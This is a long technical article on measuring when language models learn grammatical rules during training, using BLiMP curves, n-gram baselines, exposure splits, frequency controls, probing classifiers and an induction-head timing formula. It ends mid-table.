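Accuracy on a single paradigm can start far from 50%. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested a unigram model, which scores words by how common they are and ignores context. It got every pair right in seven paradigms and every pair wrong in eight. In each of these paradigms, either the grammatical sentence consistently has the more common words or the ungrammatical one does.

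Their smallest neural models also began at 0% on three of the paradigms that the unigram model failed, and then improved. A researcher who looks only for scores above chance would miss a climb from 0% to 50% on such a paradigm, even though the model has changed a great deal. The baseline for an onset should therefore be the score on that paradigm at the earliest checkpoints, which a unigram model's score helps explain.

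### Why the overall average can't date a skill

Many papers report a single BLiMP score, the average over all 67 paradigms. Like the average loss, this score can hide a change in a single skill. If a model's accuracy goes from 50% to 100% on one paradigm and nothing else changes, the average rises by only 0.75 points.

The average also weights skills by the number of paradigms written for them. Determiner-noun agreement has eight paradigms and ellipsis has two, so agreement counts four times as much. A date taken from the average mostly reflects the rules with many paradigms.

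Category averages have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports scores for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Four of the paper's paradigms contrast "that" with a question word such as "what". The model scored 95.0% and 97.5% on the two where "that" is correct, and 52.2% and 23.8% on the two where the question word is correct. A simple preference for "that" would explain these scores better than the partial knowledge of a rule suggested by their 67% average.

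### A shared order of learning

Choshen and colleagues were among the first to track BLiMP accuracy during training. They trained small GPT-2 and Transformer-XL models, recorded accuracy on each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms at each checkpoint, and correlated these 67 scores between models.

Four copies of a small GPT-2, trained from different random weights, agreed very closely by step 10,000, when they were still poor language models. A larger GPT-2 correlated with the small ones at above 0.9 when compared at equal predictive performance rather than equal steps. Training data mattered more than the random start, but its effect shrank as training went on. Choshen and colleagues conclude that models learn grammar in a largely fixed order, so a model's average accuracy predicts which paradigms it has mastered.

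This is useful for planning, because researchers can use a small run to help predict where a larger one will improve. But the correlation measures agreement on which paradigms are easy and which are hard, so it can be high even if the runs learn some paradigms in a different order. For example, if two runs agree on 65 paradigms and learn the other two in opposite orders, their results would still correlate strongly at nearly every checkpoint.

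The same study compared the neural models with simpler ones. At first, their accuracies resembled the unigram model's, but only briefly. Early on, they also resembled models that ignore the order of the preceding words more than models that use short word sequences. This later reversed, and later still the resemblance to short-sequence models weakened too. The first rise in accuracy on a paradigm may therefore come from word counts or common word pairs rather than the rule the paradigm was written to test.

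On some paradigms, accuracy fell during training, sometimes to almost zero. One of these paradigms contrasts an ordinary pronoun such as "she" with a reflexive such as "herself", and always choosing the ordinary pronoun gives a perfect score. Later work did not reproduce the decline on this paradigm. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found almost only flat, perfect curves, and Renduchintala and Bhatia's model scored 100%. Many models may share an order of learning, but the accuracy curve for a single paradigm can still depend on the model and its training data.

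### How often the curves are irregular

Bunzeck and Zarrieß classified those shapes. They trained four very small models on 10 or 100 million tokens, added six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested 19 checkpoints of each. They then labelled every curve by eye, with the help of a fitted polynomial. The table shows the distribution of labels.

| Shape | Small models | Pythia models |
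|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then level | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Flat, then a sudden rise, then level | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| U-shaped (dip, then recovery) | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Stable throughout | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Irregular (falling or never settling) | 27.2% | 22.4% |

More than a fifth of the curves in each group were irregular. Larger models had fewer irregular curves, but the paradigms that were erratic in small models often stayed erratic in large ones. In some categories, especially filler-gap sentences (which include questions with "what") and subject-verb agreement, one paradigm improved while another got worse at almost the same rate, so averaging the two would give a nearly flat line.

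These percentages are rough because the labels depend on judgment and on checkpoint spacing. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and ten of the 19 checkpoints fall in the first 10% of training. A paradigm's curve that stayed flat for the first few hundred million tokens and then jumped could look like a fast early rise if the flat stretch came before the first useful checkpoint. The paper's definition of a stable curve is also inconsistent. The text requires a standard deviation below 0.02, but a table gives 0.2, which would class many clearly rising curves as stable.

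Liu, Shen and colleagues ran their benchmark of 118 paradigms on 705 checkpoints and found U-shaped curves in Chinese too. In a case study of one U-shaped paradigm, the model learned which isolated phrase was better before it learned which whole sentence was better.

An English pair from BLiMP shows how that order could produce a dip in accuracy. "The sisters of Cheryl bake" is acceptable and "The sisters of Cheryl bakes" is not, but "Cheryl bakes" is acceptable on its own. A model that has just learned to match a verb to the nearest noun will start choosing the wrong sentence, so its accuracy falls even though it has learned something about agreement. Accuracy recovers once the model learns to match the verb to "sisters".

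A model's BLiMP scores may rise partly because it is learning words rather than syntax. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) tracked BLiMP alongside tests of whether a model can tell real words from invented ones. In models that read text as word fragments, as most do, scores on the word tests correlated highly with more than half of the BLiMP categories. Scores that rise during training tend to correlate anyway, but the correlation was much weaker in models that read single characters. This suggests that word learning and syntax learning are harder to separate in models that read word fragments.

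### All 67 paradigms in one model

Renduchintala and Bhatia also trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of web text and plotted a curve for every paradigm. Its final average was 80.1%, only slightly below the 84.2% they report for Llama-3 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Accuracy on some of its paradigms never rose above chance. One compares sentences like "Each guest was there singing" with "There was each guest singing", and the model's final accuracy was 23.2%. On another, which compares sentences like "It's himself that Mark praised" with "It's himself that praised Mark", accuracy rose early in training and then gradually fell to 36.2%. Greater scale did not reliably solve the second paradigm, since Llama-3 70B scored 49.6% on it.

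One possible explanation is that the model had seen too few sentences of these kinds. To test this, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model for each of the nine paradigms on which the 100-million-token model scored below 50%. For each new model, they replaced 1% of the data with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. For a control model, the synthetic documents targeted no paradigm.

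They report one score per paradigm for each model, so it is hard to tell a real gain from ordinary variation between runs. Their full results help because they include scores on each paradigm from ten models not trained to improve it: the original, the control and the eight that targeted something else. The table compares the range of those ten scores with the targeted model's score.

| Paradigm (acceptable example) | Ten untargeted models | Targeted model |
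|---|---|---|
| "It's himself that Mark praised" | 28.1–50.8% | 78.9% |
| "Only guests who Ann knows have ever sung" | 17.0–45.4% | 69.4% |
| "Each guest was there singing" | 6.5–23.4% | 51.8% |
| "Has Ann ever sung?" (unacceptable as a statement) | 19.2–38.3% | 44.2% |
| "Who does Ann's seeing Mark annoy?" (unacceptable) | 31.3–49.5% | 52.2% |
| "The boys who met Anna hurt themselves" | 44.9–51.9% | 46.0% |

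The bracketed notes refer to the partner sentences, "Ann has ever sung" and "Who does Ann's seeing annoy Mark?", which are both unacceptable.

On eight of the nine paradigms, the targeted model beat all ten of the others, which is good evidence that a shortage of examples was holding the scores down. The size of the improvement varied, and only four targeted models finished clearly above chance. Two stayed below 50%, and two finished at about 52%, which is within sampling error of guessing. Because the training sentences were built from the test's own template, it is also unclear whether the models learned the rule or just the template.

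About 30 sentences like "It's himself that Mark praised" were enough to bring accuracy on that paradigm to 72.3%. On the paradigm with "only", accuracy was 41.9% with the smallest dose and 31.0% with a dose ten times larger. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest a complex interaction with the rest of the data, but both scores fall within the range of the untargeted models, so ordinary variation could explain them.

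The exception was the paradigm with "The boys who met Anna hurt themselves", where no dose helped. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun, "Anna", misleads the model and that it may need many more examples.

### Reading flat, dipping and below-chance curves

If accuracy is near 100% from the first checkpoint, the curve doesn't show when the model learned the rule. The model may have learned it before that checkpoint, or word frequency may be enough to pass the test. If a unigram model also scores near 100%, the paradigm provides little evidence about when the model learned the rule.

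A flat curve near 50% is more ambiguous. The model may have no preference, or it may have a preference that is unrelated to the rule and happens to be right half the time. Comparing its answers on each pair at two checkpoints can distinguish these cases. If the answers are effectively random each time, they will match on about half the pairs, whereas a match on nearly all of them means the model has a stable preference unrelated to the rule.

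Slow early improvement is also a poor predictor of later accuracy. Warstadt and colleagues retrained Transformer-XL on datasets of different sizes and found that accuracy on island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from, rose by only 0.39 points with each doubling of the data. The model trained on the full dataset of about 100 million tokens scored 48.4%. At that rate, it would reach about 51% with 8 billion tokens. GPT-2, which they estimate was trained on about that many, scored 70.6%. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is a good reason not to extrapolate linearly from the flat part of a curve.

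A score well below 50% means the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the wrong sentence. The cause is often easier to find by reading the pairs than by studying the model. "There was" is a very common sentence opening, while "Each guest was there singing" is hardly natural English, even though BLiMP counts it as acceptable. The unacceptable sentence "It's himself that praised Mark" has the familiar pattern of "that" followed by a verb. A model could get worse at this paradigm as it gets better at predicting familiar patterns, which may be why the paradigm's curve declines.

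Accuracy can also hide progress when it is far below 50%, because it records only which sentence gets the higher probability. The margin, log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable), measures the size of the difference. A model's average margin could improve from −4 to −2.5 nats while its accuracy rose only from 0% to 2%. Popa and colleagues compute such a margin from SLOR scores, which requires no extra model runs because the probabilities have already been computed.

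A U-shaped accuracy curve makes it unclear which checkpoint a threshold should mark as the onset of a skill. Suppose accuracy at four checkpoints is 72%, 48%, 55% and 81%, and the threshold is 65%. The model is above the threshold at the first checkpoint, drops below it, and is above it again at the fourth. The early score may come from word frequency, so the fourth checkpoint is the better estimate of onset, provided that later scores stay above the threshold. Both checkpoints are worth reporting.

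When a curve falls, researchers should check the related paradigms before concluding that the model has forgotten anything. If accuracy falls where "that" is correct and rises where "what" is correct, the model's general preference may have shifted toward "what". In that case, neither curve alone would show when the model learned the rule.

### Versions for other languages

Researchers have built similar benchmarks for other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish, Italian and Romanian. Popa and colleagues describe how differently these were built. The Japanese set takes its pairs from the linguistics literature, and the Russian set alters sentences from existing text. The Dutch set has 100 pairs per paradigm, ten written by hand and 90 produced semi-automatically and then checked by people. MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages but tests only agreement with the subject.

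Popa and colleagues' own benchmark covers 50 types of contrast, including some that English lacks, such as marking certain direct objects with "pe". It has 493 pairs written by linguists, each judged by at least 50 native speakers, and 5,942 pairs that a language model helped write and people then checked. The human testing is much more thorough than BLiMP's.

They also trained small Romanian models on 15 datasets of between 100,000 and 8.2 million words. Accuracy rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in data. When they gave models with 1 million words as many training updates as models with 10 million, the gap remained, so the amount of different text mattered as well as the length of training. For a run that repeats its data, it is therefore useful to plot accuracy against both the training step and the amount of new text.

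Scores from different languages are hard to compare, even for paradigms with similar names. The pairs differ in length and difficulty, and the models split words into tokens differently. Any of these differences could make a skill appear earlier in Dutch than in Russian.

### Where fully trained models stand

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025. Eleven of them report BLiMP scores by category, giving 368 results for fully trained models. All but eight of these results are above the baseline, and the best model matches or exceeds human accuracy in seven of the 11 categories compared.

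The human figures come from individual judgments in Warstadt and colleagues' validation, which agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time overall and only 83.9% of the time for one category. These figures may be low partly because workers' attention lapsed. A model that scores above this level agrees with BLiMP's labels more often than a typical crowd worker did.

Models did best on agreement, with a median above 85% in every agreement category. Medians were below 75% for binding (which governs words like "himself"), argument structure, quantifiers, island effects, words like "ever", and verbs that take an infinitive. These categories depend more on meaning than agreement does. The strongest models tended to lead in every category and the weakest tended to trail, so models seem to differ more in general ability than in particular skills.

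These figures help with choosing a threshold. If it were 90%, many models would never reach it in the harder categories, even at the end of training. If it were 60%, models would pass some paradigms at the first checkpoint on word frequency alone. Setting a separate threshold for each paradigm, partway between its early score and the level that comparable trained models reach, avoids both problems.

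## Whether minimal-pair accuracy shows that a grammatical rule was learned

A model may prefer "this sketch" to "this sketches" because the phrase "this sketch" appeared in its training data, because "sketch" is a more common word than "sketches", or because it has learned that "this" needs a singular noun. All three produce the same answer on BLiMP, but they can emerge at very different points in training. An accuracy curve shows when a model learned the rule only if the researcher can exclude familiar phrases and word frequency as explanations.

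### Passing BLiMP without grammar

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that many BLiMP paradigms don't test knowledge of sentence structure. Templates generate the pairs, so all the pairs in a paradigm have nearly the same structure. In four of the six subject-verb agreement paradigms, the verb comes directly after its subject, so a model only needs to know which words tend to occur together. The other two put another noun between them, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", but the subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by matching every verb to the first noun.

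To measure the problem, they wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that used only surface features, such as a word's position, ending or presence in the sentence. These rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP, about the same as the 84.2% that Renduchintala and Bhatia report for Llama-3 70B, and were perfect on 14 of the 67 paradigms. The comparison favors the rules because the people who wrote them knew which sentences were acceptable, whereas a language model has to learn from ordinary text. The result shows that a system can do well on BLiMP without grammar, but it doesn't show that language models do so.

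Baselines that learn from text are a fairer test. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models, which predict each item from the four before it, on about 5 million words of speech to children. One model used words and the other used parts of speech. They compared both with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text. At least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on about a third of the BLiMP paradigms (the paper gives the count as both 21 and 23).

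A combined score, which counted a pair as correct if either 5-gram model got it right, beat BabyBERTa on 48 paradigms. This is weak evidence, because two models guessing independently would score 75% by the same rule.

A 5-gram baseline is most informative on the pairs it gets wrong, because a neural model that gets them right has learned something the 5-gram model couldn't. The original BLiMP paper tested a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news. The model scored close to the neural models when the verb directly followed its subject, but far below chance when another noun came between them. A neural model that gets these harder pairs right may still have learned only to make the verb agree with the first noun.

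The baseline also needs to split text into units that suit the language, because a failure caused by unsuitable units is only weak evidence about whether the pairs require grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for words such as "ever", reports an average 5-gram accuracy of 63.2%. The baseline used characters for Chinese. Turkish marks negation inside the word, which is hard for a model that treats whole words as units.

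Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger as an alternative to BLiMP. It contains 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook. Each type has eight plausible handmade sentences, and native speakers rated how acceptable each sentence was. But a trigram model, which uses only two words of context, matched BabyBERTa on LI-Adger's 2,391 pairs, so a dataset with more varied sentences still needs a baseline.

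*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that loosely matched pairs can make a model's grammar look worse than it is. If the unacceptable sentence expresses a more ordinary message, a model that has learned the rule may still give that sentence the higher probability. The paper cites the 2023 re-examination as an example of this risk. Varied sentences are therefore useful only if both sentences in each pair express nearly the same message.

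### Splitting pairs by whether the model saw the phrase

A researcher with access to the training text can check for familiar phrases directly. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) divided BLiMP pairs by whether their key words had appeared together in training. They wanted to know whether models learn familiar phrases first and handle unfamiliar ones only later, as in grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones.

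They extracted a critical phrase from each sentence in a pair, an unbroken stretch of words containing the word that changes and the context needed to judge it. "Raymond is selling this sketch" gives "this sketch", and its unacceptable partner gives "this sketches". For "Paula references Robert" and its partner, the phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They lowercased the phrases, removed final punctuation and searched for exact matches in the part of C4, a large collection of web text, that the models were trained on.

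A pair counted as exposed if either of its phrases appeared, and as unexposed if neither did. A pair can therefore be exposed because of its unacceptable phrase, which may be grammatical in another context. For example, "student perform" is wrong in "The student perform" but fine in "helped the student perform well".

They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model. For each paradigm, they found the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs and the first at which it did so on the unexposed pairs:

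lag = t(unexposed, 80%) − t(exposed, 80%)

If exposed pairs reach 80% at step 500 and unexposed pairs at step 900, the lag is 400 steps, or about 40 million tokens.

All but six paradigms were unsuitable. In 19, accuracy was already at least 70% in the first few checkpoints, and in 27 it never reached 80%. In others, the contrast spanned the whole sentence, fewer than 100 pairs were exposed, or accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%.

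| Paradigm | What changes | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in steps (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement 1 | noun | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner-noun agreement 2 | determiner | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject-verb agreement 1 | verb | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject-verb agreement 2 | subject noun | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | verb form | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
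| "There is soon to be a cat" | predicate | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Any two groups of pairs may reach 80% accuracy at different times by chance, especially if one is small. With 127 pairs and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. To allow for this, Muckatira and colleagues made 1,000 random splits of each paradigm with the same group sizes and measured the lag in each. The p-value is (c + 1)/1,001, where c is the number of random splits with a lag at least as long as the real one. For example, if c is 2, p is about 0.003.

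In five of the six suitable paradigms, the lag was significant at the 5% level in at least two runs. The sixth, the second determiner-noun paradigm, had no lag and was then left out of the main analysis, which therefore covers only paradigms that showed the effect. The smaller and larger models also generally learned the exposed pairs first.

The 35-million-parameter model usually reached 80% on the unexposed pairs before the 130-million-parameter model did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to generalize sooner. But the largest model trained at half the learning rate of the others, which could have slowed it down.

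### What the exposure split leaves open

A model may have seen many examples of a rule even when the phrase used to test it is unexposed. A model that has never read "this sketch" may have read "this lamp", "this house" and thousands of other examples of "this" with a singular noun. It may even have read "this quick sketch", which doesn't count as a match. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge this limit. High accuracy on unexposed pairs shows that the model can go beyond the exact phrases it has read, but it can't show that it learned the rule without examples of it.

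The split also doesn't separate exposure from word frequency, because phrases made of common words are more likely to appear in the training text. The random splits control for group size, but they mix common and rare words, so they can't rule out frequency as the cause of the lag.

The two determiner-noun paradigms suggest that frequency matters. They test the same rule and have nearly the same share of exposed pairs, but only the one in which the noun changes has a lag. In that paradigm, a model that favors the more common form of a noun will choose "sketch" over "sketches" regardless of the determiner. In the other paradigm, only the determiner changes, so the noun's frequency matters less. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the paradigm without a lag has only 117 unexposed pairs, and a lag much shorter than 100 steps could fall between checkpoints.

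The starting accuracies support the same conclusion. For the paradigm in which the noun changes, Muckatira and colleagues report an accuracy of 21% at step 100 alongside their log-probability margins, but an average of 56.7% for the whole paradigm over steps 100 to 300. The lower figure probably covers only the unexposed pairs. If so, the model did much worse on these pairs than on the others when it had read only about 10 million tokens, possibly because pairs whose correct noun form is the rarer one are more likely to be unexposed, and a model that relies on word frequency gets exactly those pairs wrong.

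Another problem is that the split covers the whole training period, so a pair whose phrase first appears at step 1,800 counts as exposed at step 500, before the model has trained on that phrase. Updating the split at each checkpoint would fix this, but pairs would then move between groups.

Finally, success on unexposed pairs doesn't exclude a simple local rule. In "this sketch", "Paula references" and "students perform", the two words that must agree are next to each other. In the study, attention from the changed word to the relevant context word rose sharply in a few heads during the lag, by about 0.8 in one head for determiner-noun agreement. But a head that learned to always attend to the previous token would show the same increase.

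### Matching words for frequency

Test pairs can also be designed to control for word frequency. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on speech to children with models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. CLAMS, an existing set of agreement pairs, did not suit both kinds of model equally. Its noun "author", for example, appears 673 times in the English Wikipedia text but only twice in the speech to children.

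They chose nouns and verbs that appear in both collections and sorted them into ten frequency bins, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They took a noun and a verb from each bin so that the tests covered rare words as well as common ones. They built one set of pairs from each collection's frequencies, for a total of 16,400 English pairs.

The verb stays the same within each pair and the subject changes, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The score compares only the probability of the verb:

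Δ = log P(verb | correct subject) − log P(verb | incorrect subject)

If "arrives" has a probability of 0.002 after the singular subject and 0.0005 after the plural one, Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Both sentences use the same verb, so its overall frequency and the number of tokens it splits into can't favor either one. If the verb changed instead of the subject, both factors could affect the comparison.

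Accuracy still depended on the words in the pairs. A model trained on French speech to children scored 78% on pairs based on word frequencies in that speech and 67% on pairs based on word frequencies in Wikipedia, although both sets tested the same grammar. If reaching 70% marked the checkpoint where a skill was learned, the model would meet that threshold only on the first set.

Padovani and colleagues also used a regression to measure how much of the variation in Δ depended on the frequencies of the verb and the two subject nouns. Frequency tended to explain less of this variation in models that did better on the test, but the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and each language had at most ten nouns and ten verbs. The regression would be more useful across checkpoints. If accuracy rises while frequency explains less of Δ, the model is probably relying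 on something more general than familiar words.

### Learning words and learning syntax

A model can also do badly on a grammar test because it hasn't yet learned the words. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* tests word learning with pairs such as "sending" and the invented "monding". The model gets only a space as context before each word, and it passes if it assigns the real word a higher probability.

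On common words, the best subword model, which reads text as word fragments, scored 87.8%, while the smallest character model, with about half a million parameters, scored 97.6%. The subword models did much better when the word appeared in a suitable sentence, so their low scores may partly reflect how unusual it is for a word to appear alone.

In the character models, word recognition rose quickly and most syntax scores improved later. In the subword models, the two rose together, although the study had only 19 checkpoints and could have missed a short gap.

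The order in which models learn words and syntax is clearer when word knowledge is tested in a different way. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) extended the frequency-matched agreement pairs to two more training collections and compared them with tests of verb meaning. One such test pairs "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" with the same sentence using "try", a verb of similar frequency, in place of "sit". Models learned to choose the right verb before they became reliable at agreement, and the gap was widest for models trained on speech, especially speech to children. Whether models learn words before syntax therefore depends on how word knowledge is defined.

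### Removing the evidence for a rule

The most direct way to test whether a model needs examples of a rule is to remove them from the training text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement. "The dogs play" fits both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun, while "The dogs on the donkey play" fits only the subject rule. They used an automatic parser to remove sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, as well as deeply nested sentences, which might also reveal the structure.

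They mainly wanted to know whether a rule learned in one language carries over to another, so they trained each model in two stages. The first stage used English, German, Russian or Japanese text, either filtered or with informative sentences making up half of it. The second stage always used filtered English. Comparing the models trained on English in both stages shows the effect of evidence within one language. Accuracy for these models on CLAMS was 56.0% without informative sentences and 61.5% with them.

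This control is stronger than the exposure split because it removes whole sentence types, not just exact phrases. However, parsers make mistakes, and other constructions may provide indirect evidence of the rule. The gain was also modest, and the models were far from reliable even with the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that examples help, but it doesn't show when a model masters the rule.

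### Natural and synthetic pairs

The choice of test pairs can reverse a result. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the same models on synthetic pairs from CLAMS and natural pairs from MultiBLiMP. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) takes its pairs from collections of real sentences annotated for grammar, not from templates. When English came first, the informative sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 points on CLAMS and 8.5 on MultiBLiMP. When German came first, they raised accuracy by 1.7 points on CLAMS but lowered it by 2.5 on MultiBLiMP.

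Yamaguchi and colleagues rely more on CLAMS than on the natural pairs because CLAMS has many more pairs and its templates control where the misleading noun appears. The natural pairs are few, and some contain common words or familiar combinations that make the answer easier for reasons unrelated to agreement.

Synthetic pairs isolate a rule better because the researcher controls what varies, while natural pairs show whether the model applies the rule in sentences people write. If accuracy rises on synthetic pairs but not on natural ones, the model may have learned to handle only the template's simple vocabulary and structure. If it rises only on natural pairs, familiar word combinations are a likely explanation. A small difference between the two may be noise.

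### Whether accuracy dates knowledge or its use

Even on perfectly controlled pairs, a trained classifier can succeed before the model itself prefers the correct sentence. *Learning to Read Out* measures this delay on several agreement tests. The prompt stops just before the verb, and the classifier predicts whether the subject is singular or plural from the model's last hidden vector. The table shows the results as percentages.

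| Test | Model | Classifier, untrained model | Classifier, step 512 | Model's choice, step 512 | Model's choice, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | Pythia-6.9B | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 |
| "The judge by the street" | Pythia-6.9B | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 |
| "The author that admires the senators" | Pythia-1B | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 |
| BLiMP "himself" and "herself" | Pythia-6.9B | 60 | 63 | 48 | 90 |

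At step 512, the hidden vectors in all three verb tests encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, but the models' choices were no better than chance. The BLiMP test showed no such delay, so the delay isn't universal. In the first two tests, the choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

The classifier's success is limited evidence of grammar, because knowing that "keys" is plural is different from knowing that a verb must agree with it. In the "keys to the cabinet" set, the second noun is always singular, so a classifier could succeed by detecting a plural noun anywhere in the prompt. The "judge by the street" set is more convincing because the two nouns differ in number in nearly half the prompts, sometimes with the first noun plural and sometimes with the second.

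High accuracy at initialization is another reason for caution, and it also occurs outside the two-name task. On tests of which of two numbers was larger or smaller, classifiers scored 86% on an untrained Pythia-6.9B, probably by learning each number's value from its token. Only the gain over the untrained model can be evidence of learning, so the first column of the table matters.

Part of the delay may come from the model's final step. To compute a logit, a model multiplies its last hidden vector by a vector for the candidate token. The token vectors, which the paper calls the readout, also have to be learned. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for 80.0% of the "keys to the cabinet" prompts. Using the fully trained model's readout with the same hidden vectors raised this to 92.5%. But rotating the fully trained readout to line up with the step-1,000 readout reduced accuracy to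 56.6%, so the gain doesn't simply mean the early readout was worse.

A training experiment gives better evidence. It compared three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The faster the readout learned, the sooner the model's outputs caught up with a trained classifier, yet the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. The experiment measured predictions of how common the next token would be, not grammar, and ran each setting only once, but it suggests that a training setting with little effect on the finished model can change when a skill appears in its output.

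Minimal-pair accuracy therefore shows when a model begins to use a rule, or something that gives the same answers. Showing when the model first represented the relevant information also requires a trained classifier.

### Earlier evidence from attention in BERT

An earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for when grammar appeared inside the model and in its answers. It followed three training runs of BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a missing word. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The study tracked both how well attention recovered these links in annotated newspaper text and average BLiMP accuracy.

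It dated each change by finding where a curve bends upward most sharply:

break = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of training steps. If accuracy at four evenly spaced checkpoints is 52%, 53%, 61% and 66%, the value is 7 points at the second checkpoint and −3 at the third. The break is therefore at the second checkpoint, just before accuracy starts to climb.

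In all three runs, the attention links appeared abruptly and BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterward. The order alone doesn't show that the links caused the improvement, so the study added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the links didn't form and the usual rise in BLiMP accuracy didn't happen. Rewarding the links made them form sooner, but the model was worse later in training.

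This is strong evidence that BERT needs attention links between related words to develop good grammar. It is weaker evidence that these links are the grammar, because blocking them also cuts off information about meaning and common word combinations. Among ordinary runs with different random starts, the strength of the links didn't correlate with the model's abilities. The results also use the BLiMP average, so we can't tell from them which rules depended on the links. And because BERT has access to later words, its timing is a poor guide to that of models that read from left to right.

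### Controls for a credible syntax onset

The most useful control is a set of minimal pairs on which simpler rules fail. Testing agreement this way requires more than one kind of sentence, and the table shows how three rules would perform on two kinds.

| Rule the model follows | "The keys to the cabinet are" | "Behind the cabinets, the key is" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the nearest noun | fails | passes |
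| Match the first noun | passes | fails |
| Match the subject | passes | passes |

Accuracy on subject-verb agreement is best plotted separately for items where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject and items where the two match. A model that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would score 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second, and the average of 50% would look like guessing. The onset of the subject rule is when accuracy is high on both.

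A 5-gram model trained on the same text should score near or below chance on these pairs. If it does well, familiar word sequences could also explain the neural model's success. Keeping the verb the same within each pair and scoring only the verb removes the effects of its frequency and length. The subject nouns should come from several frequency bins, with singular and plural answers equally common in each.

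If the training text is available, it is worth splitting the pairs by exposure, but the random splits should swap pairs only within the same frequency bin. A lag longer than in nearly all of those splits would be much better evidence that seeing the exact phrase matters. The curve for unexposed pairs is better for estimating when a general rule was learned, as long as there are enough of them. With 500 pairs, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 1.8 points, half what it is with 127.

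Checks on word knowledge help explain a late onset. If the model can't yet tell the test's nouns and verbs from invented words, its failures may have little to do with agreement. Repeating the test with the most common words shows whether the model already applies the rule to familiar words. If it does, the later rise in accuracy on rare words shows when the model extended the rule to them, and both dates are worth reporting.

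## Choosing checkpoints and dating an onset

A series of checkpoints can only place an onset between two saves. Pythia has public checkpoints at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. If a skill is missing at step 512 and present at step 1,000, it appeared somewhere within a span of about 1 billion tokens. If the skill is already present at the first checkpoint after initialization, the researcher knows only the latest point at which it could have appeared.

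Saving checkpoints at the right points in training therefore requires some idea of when the skill will appear. For induction heads, a formula gives a rough estimate before training starts.

### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, with various batch sizes and context lengths, and the other six were Pythia models. The formula is:

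U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

Here U is the number of weight updates before the best head's prefix-matching score starts to climb, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context length in tokens. Multiplying U by B and C gives the number of training tokens.

Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Since 1,024^0.37 is about 13 and 2,048^0.62 is about 113, U is 574,000 / (13 × 113), or about 390 updates. Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so 390 updates cover 0.8 billion. With the same number of sequences but 4,096 tokens in each, U falls to about 250 updates, but each update covers twice as many tokens, so the total rises to 1.1 billion.

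The formula doesn't include model size because it made no significant difference to the fit. It also doesn't include the learning rate, the training text or the vocabulary, although Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the date.

They trained models from three random seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. The table compares the formula's predicted date with the average observed date, converted from the paper's logarithms, which appear to be base 10.

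| Sequences per batch | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
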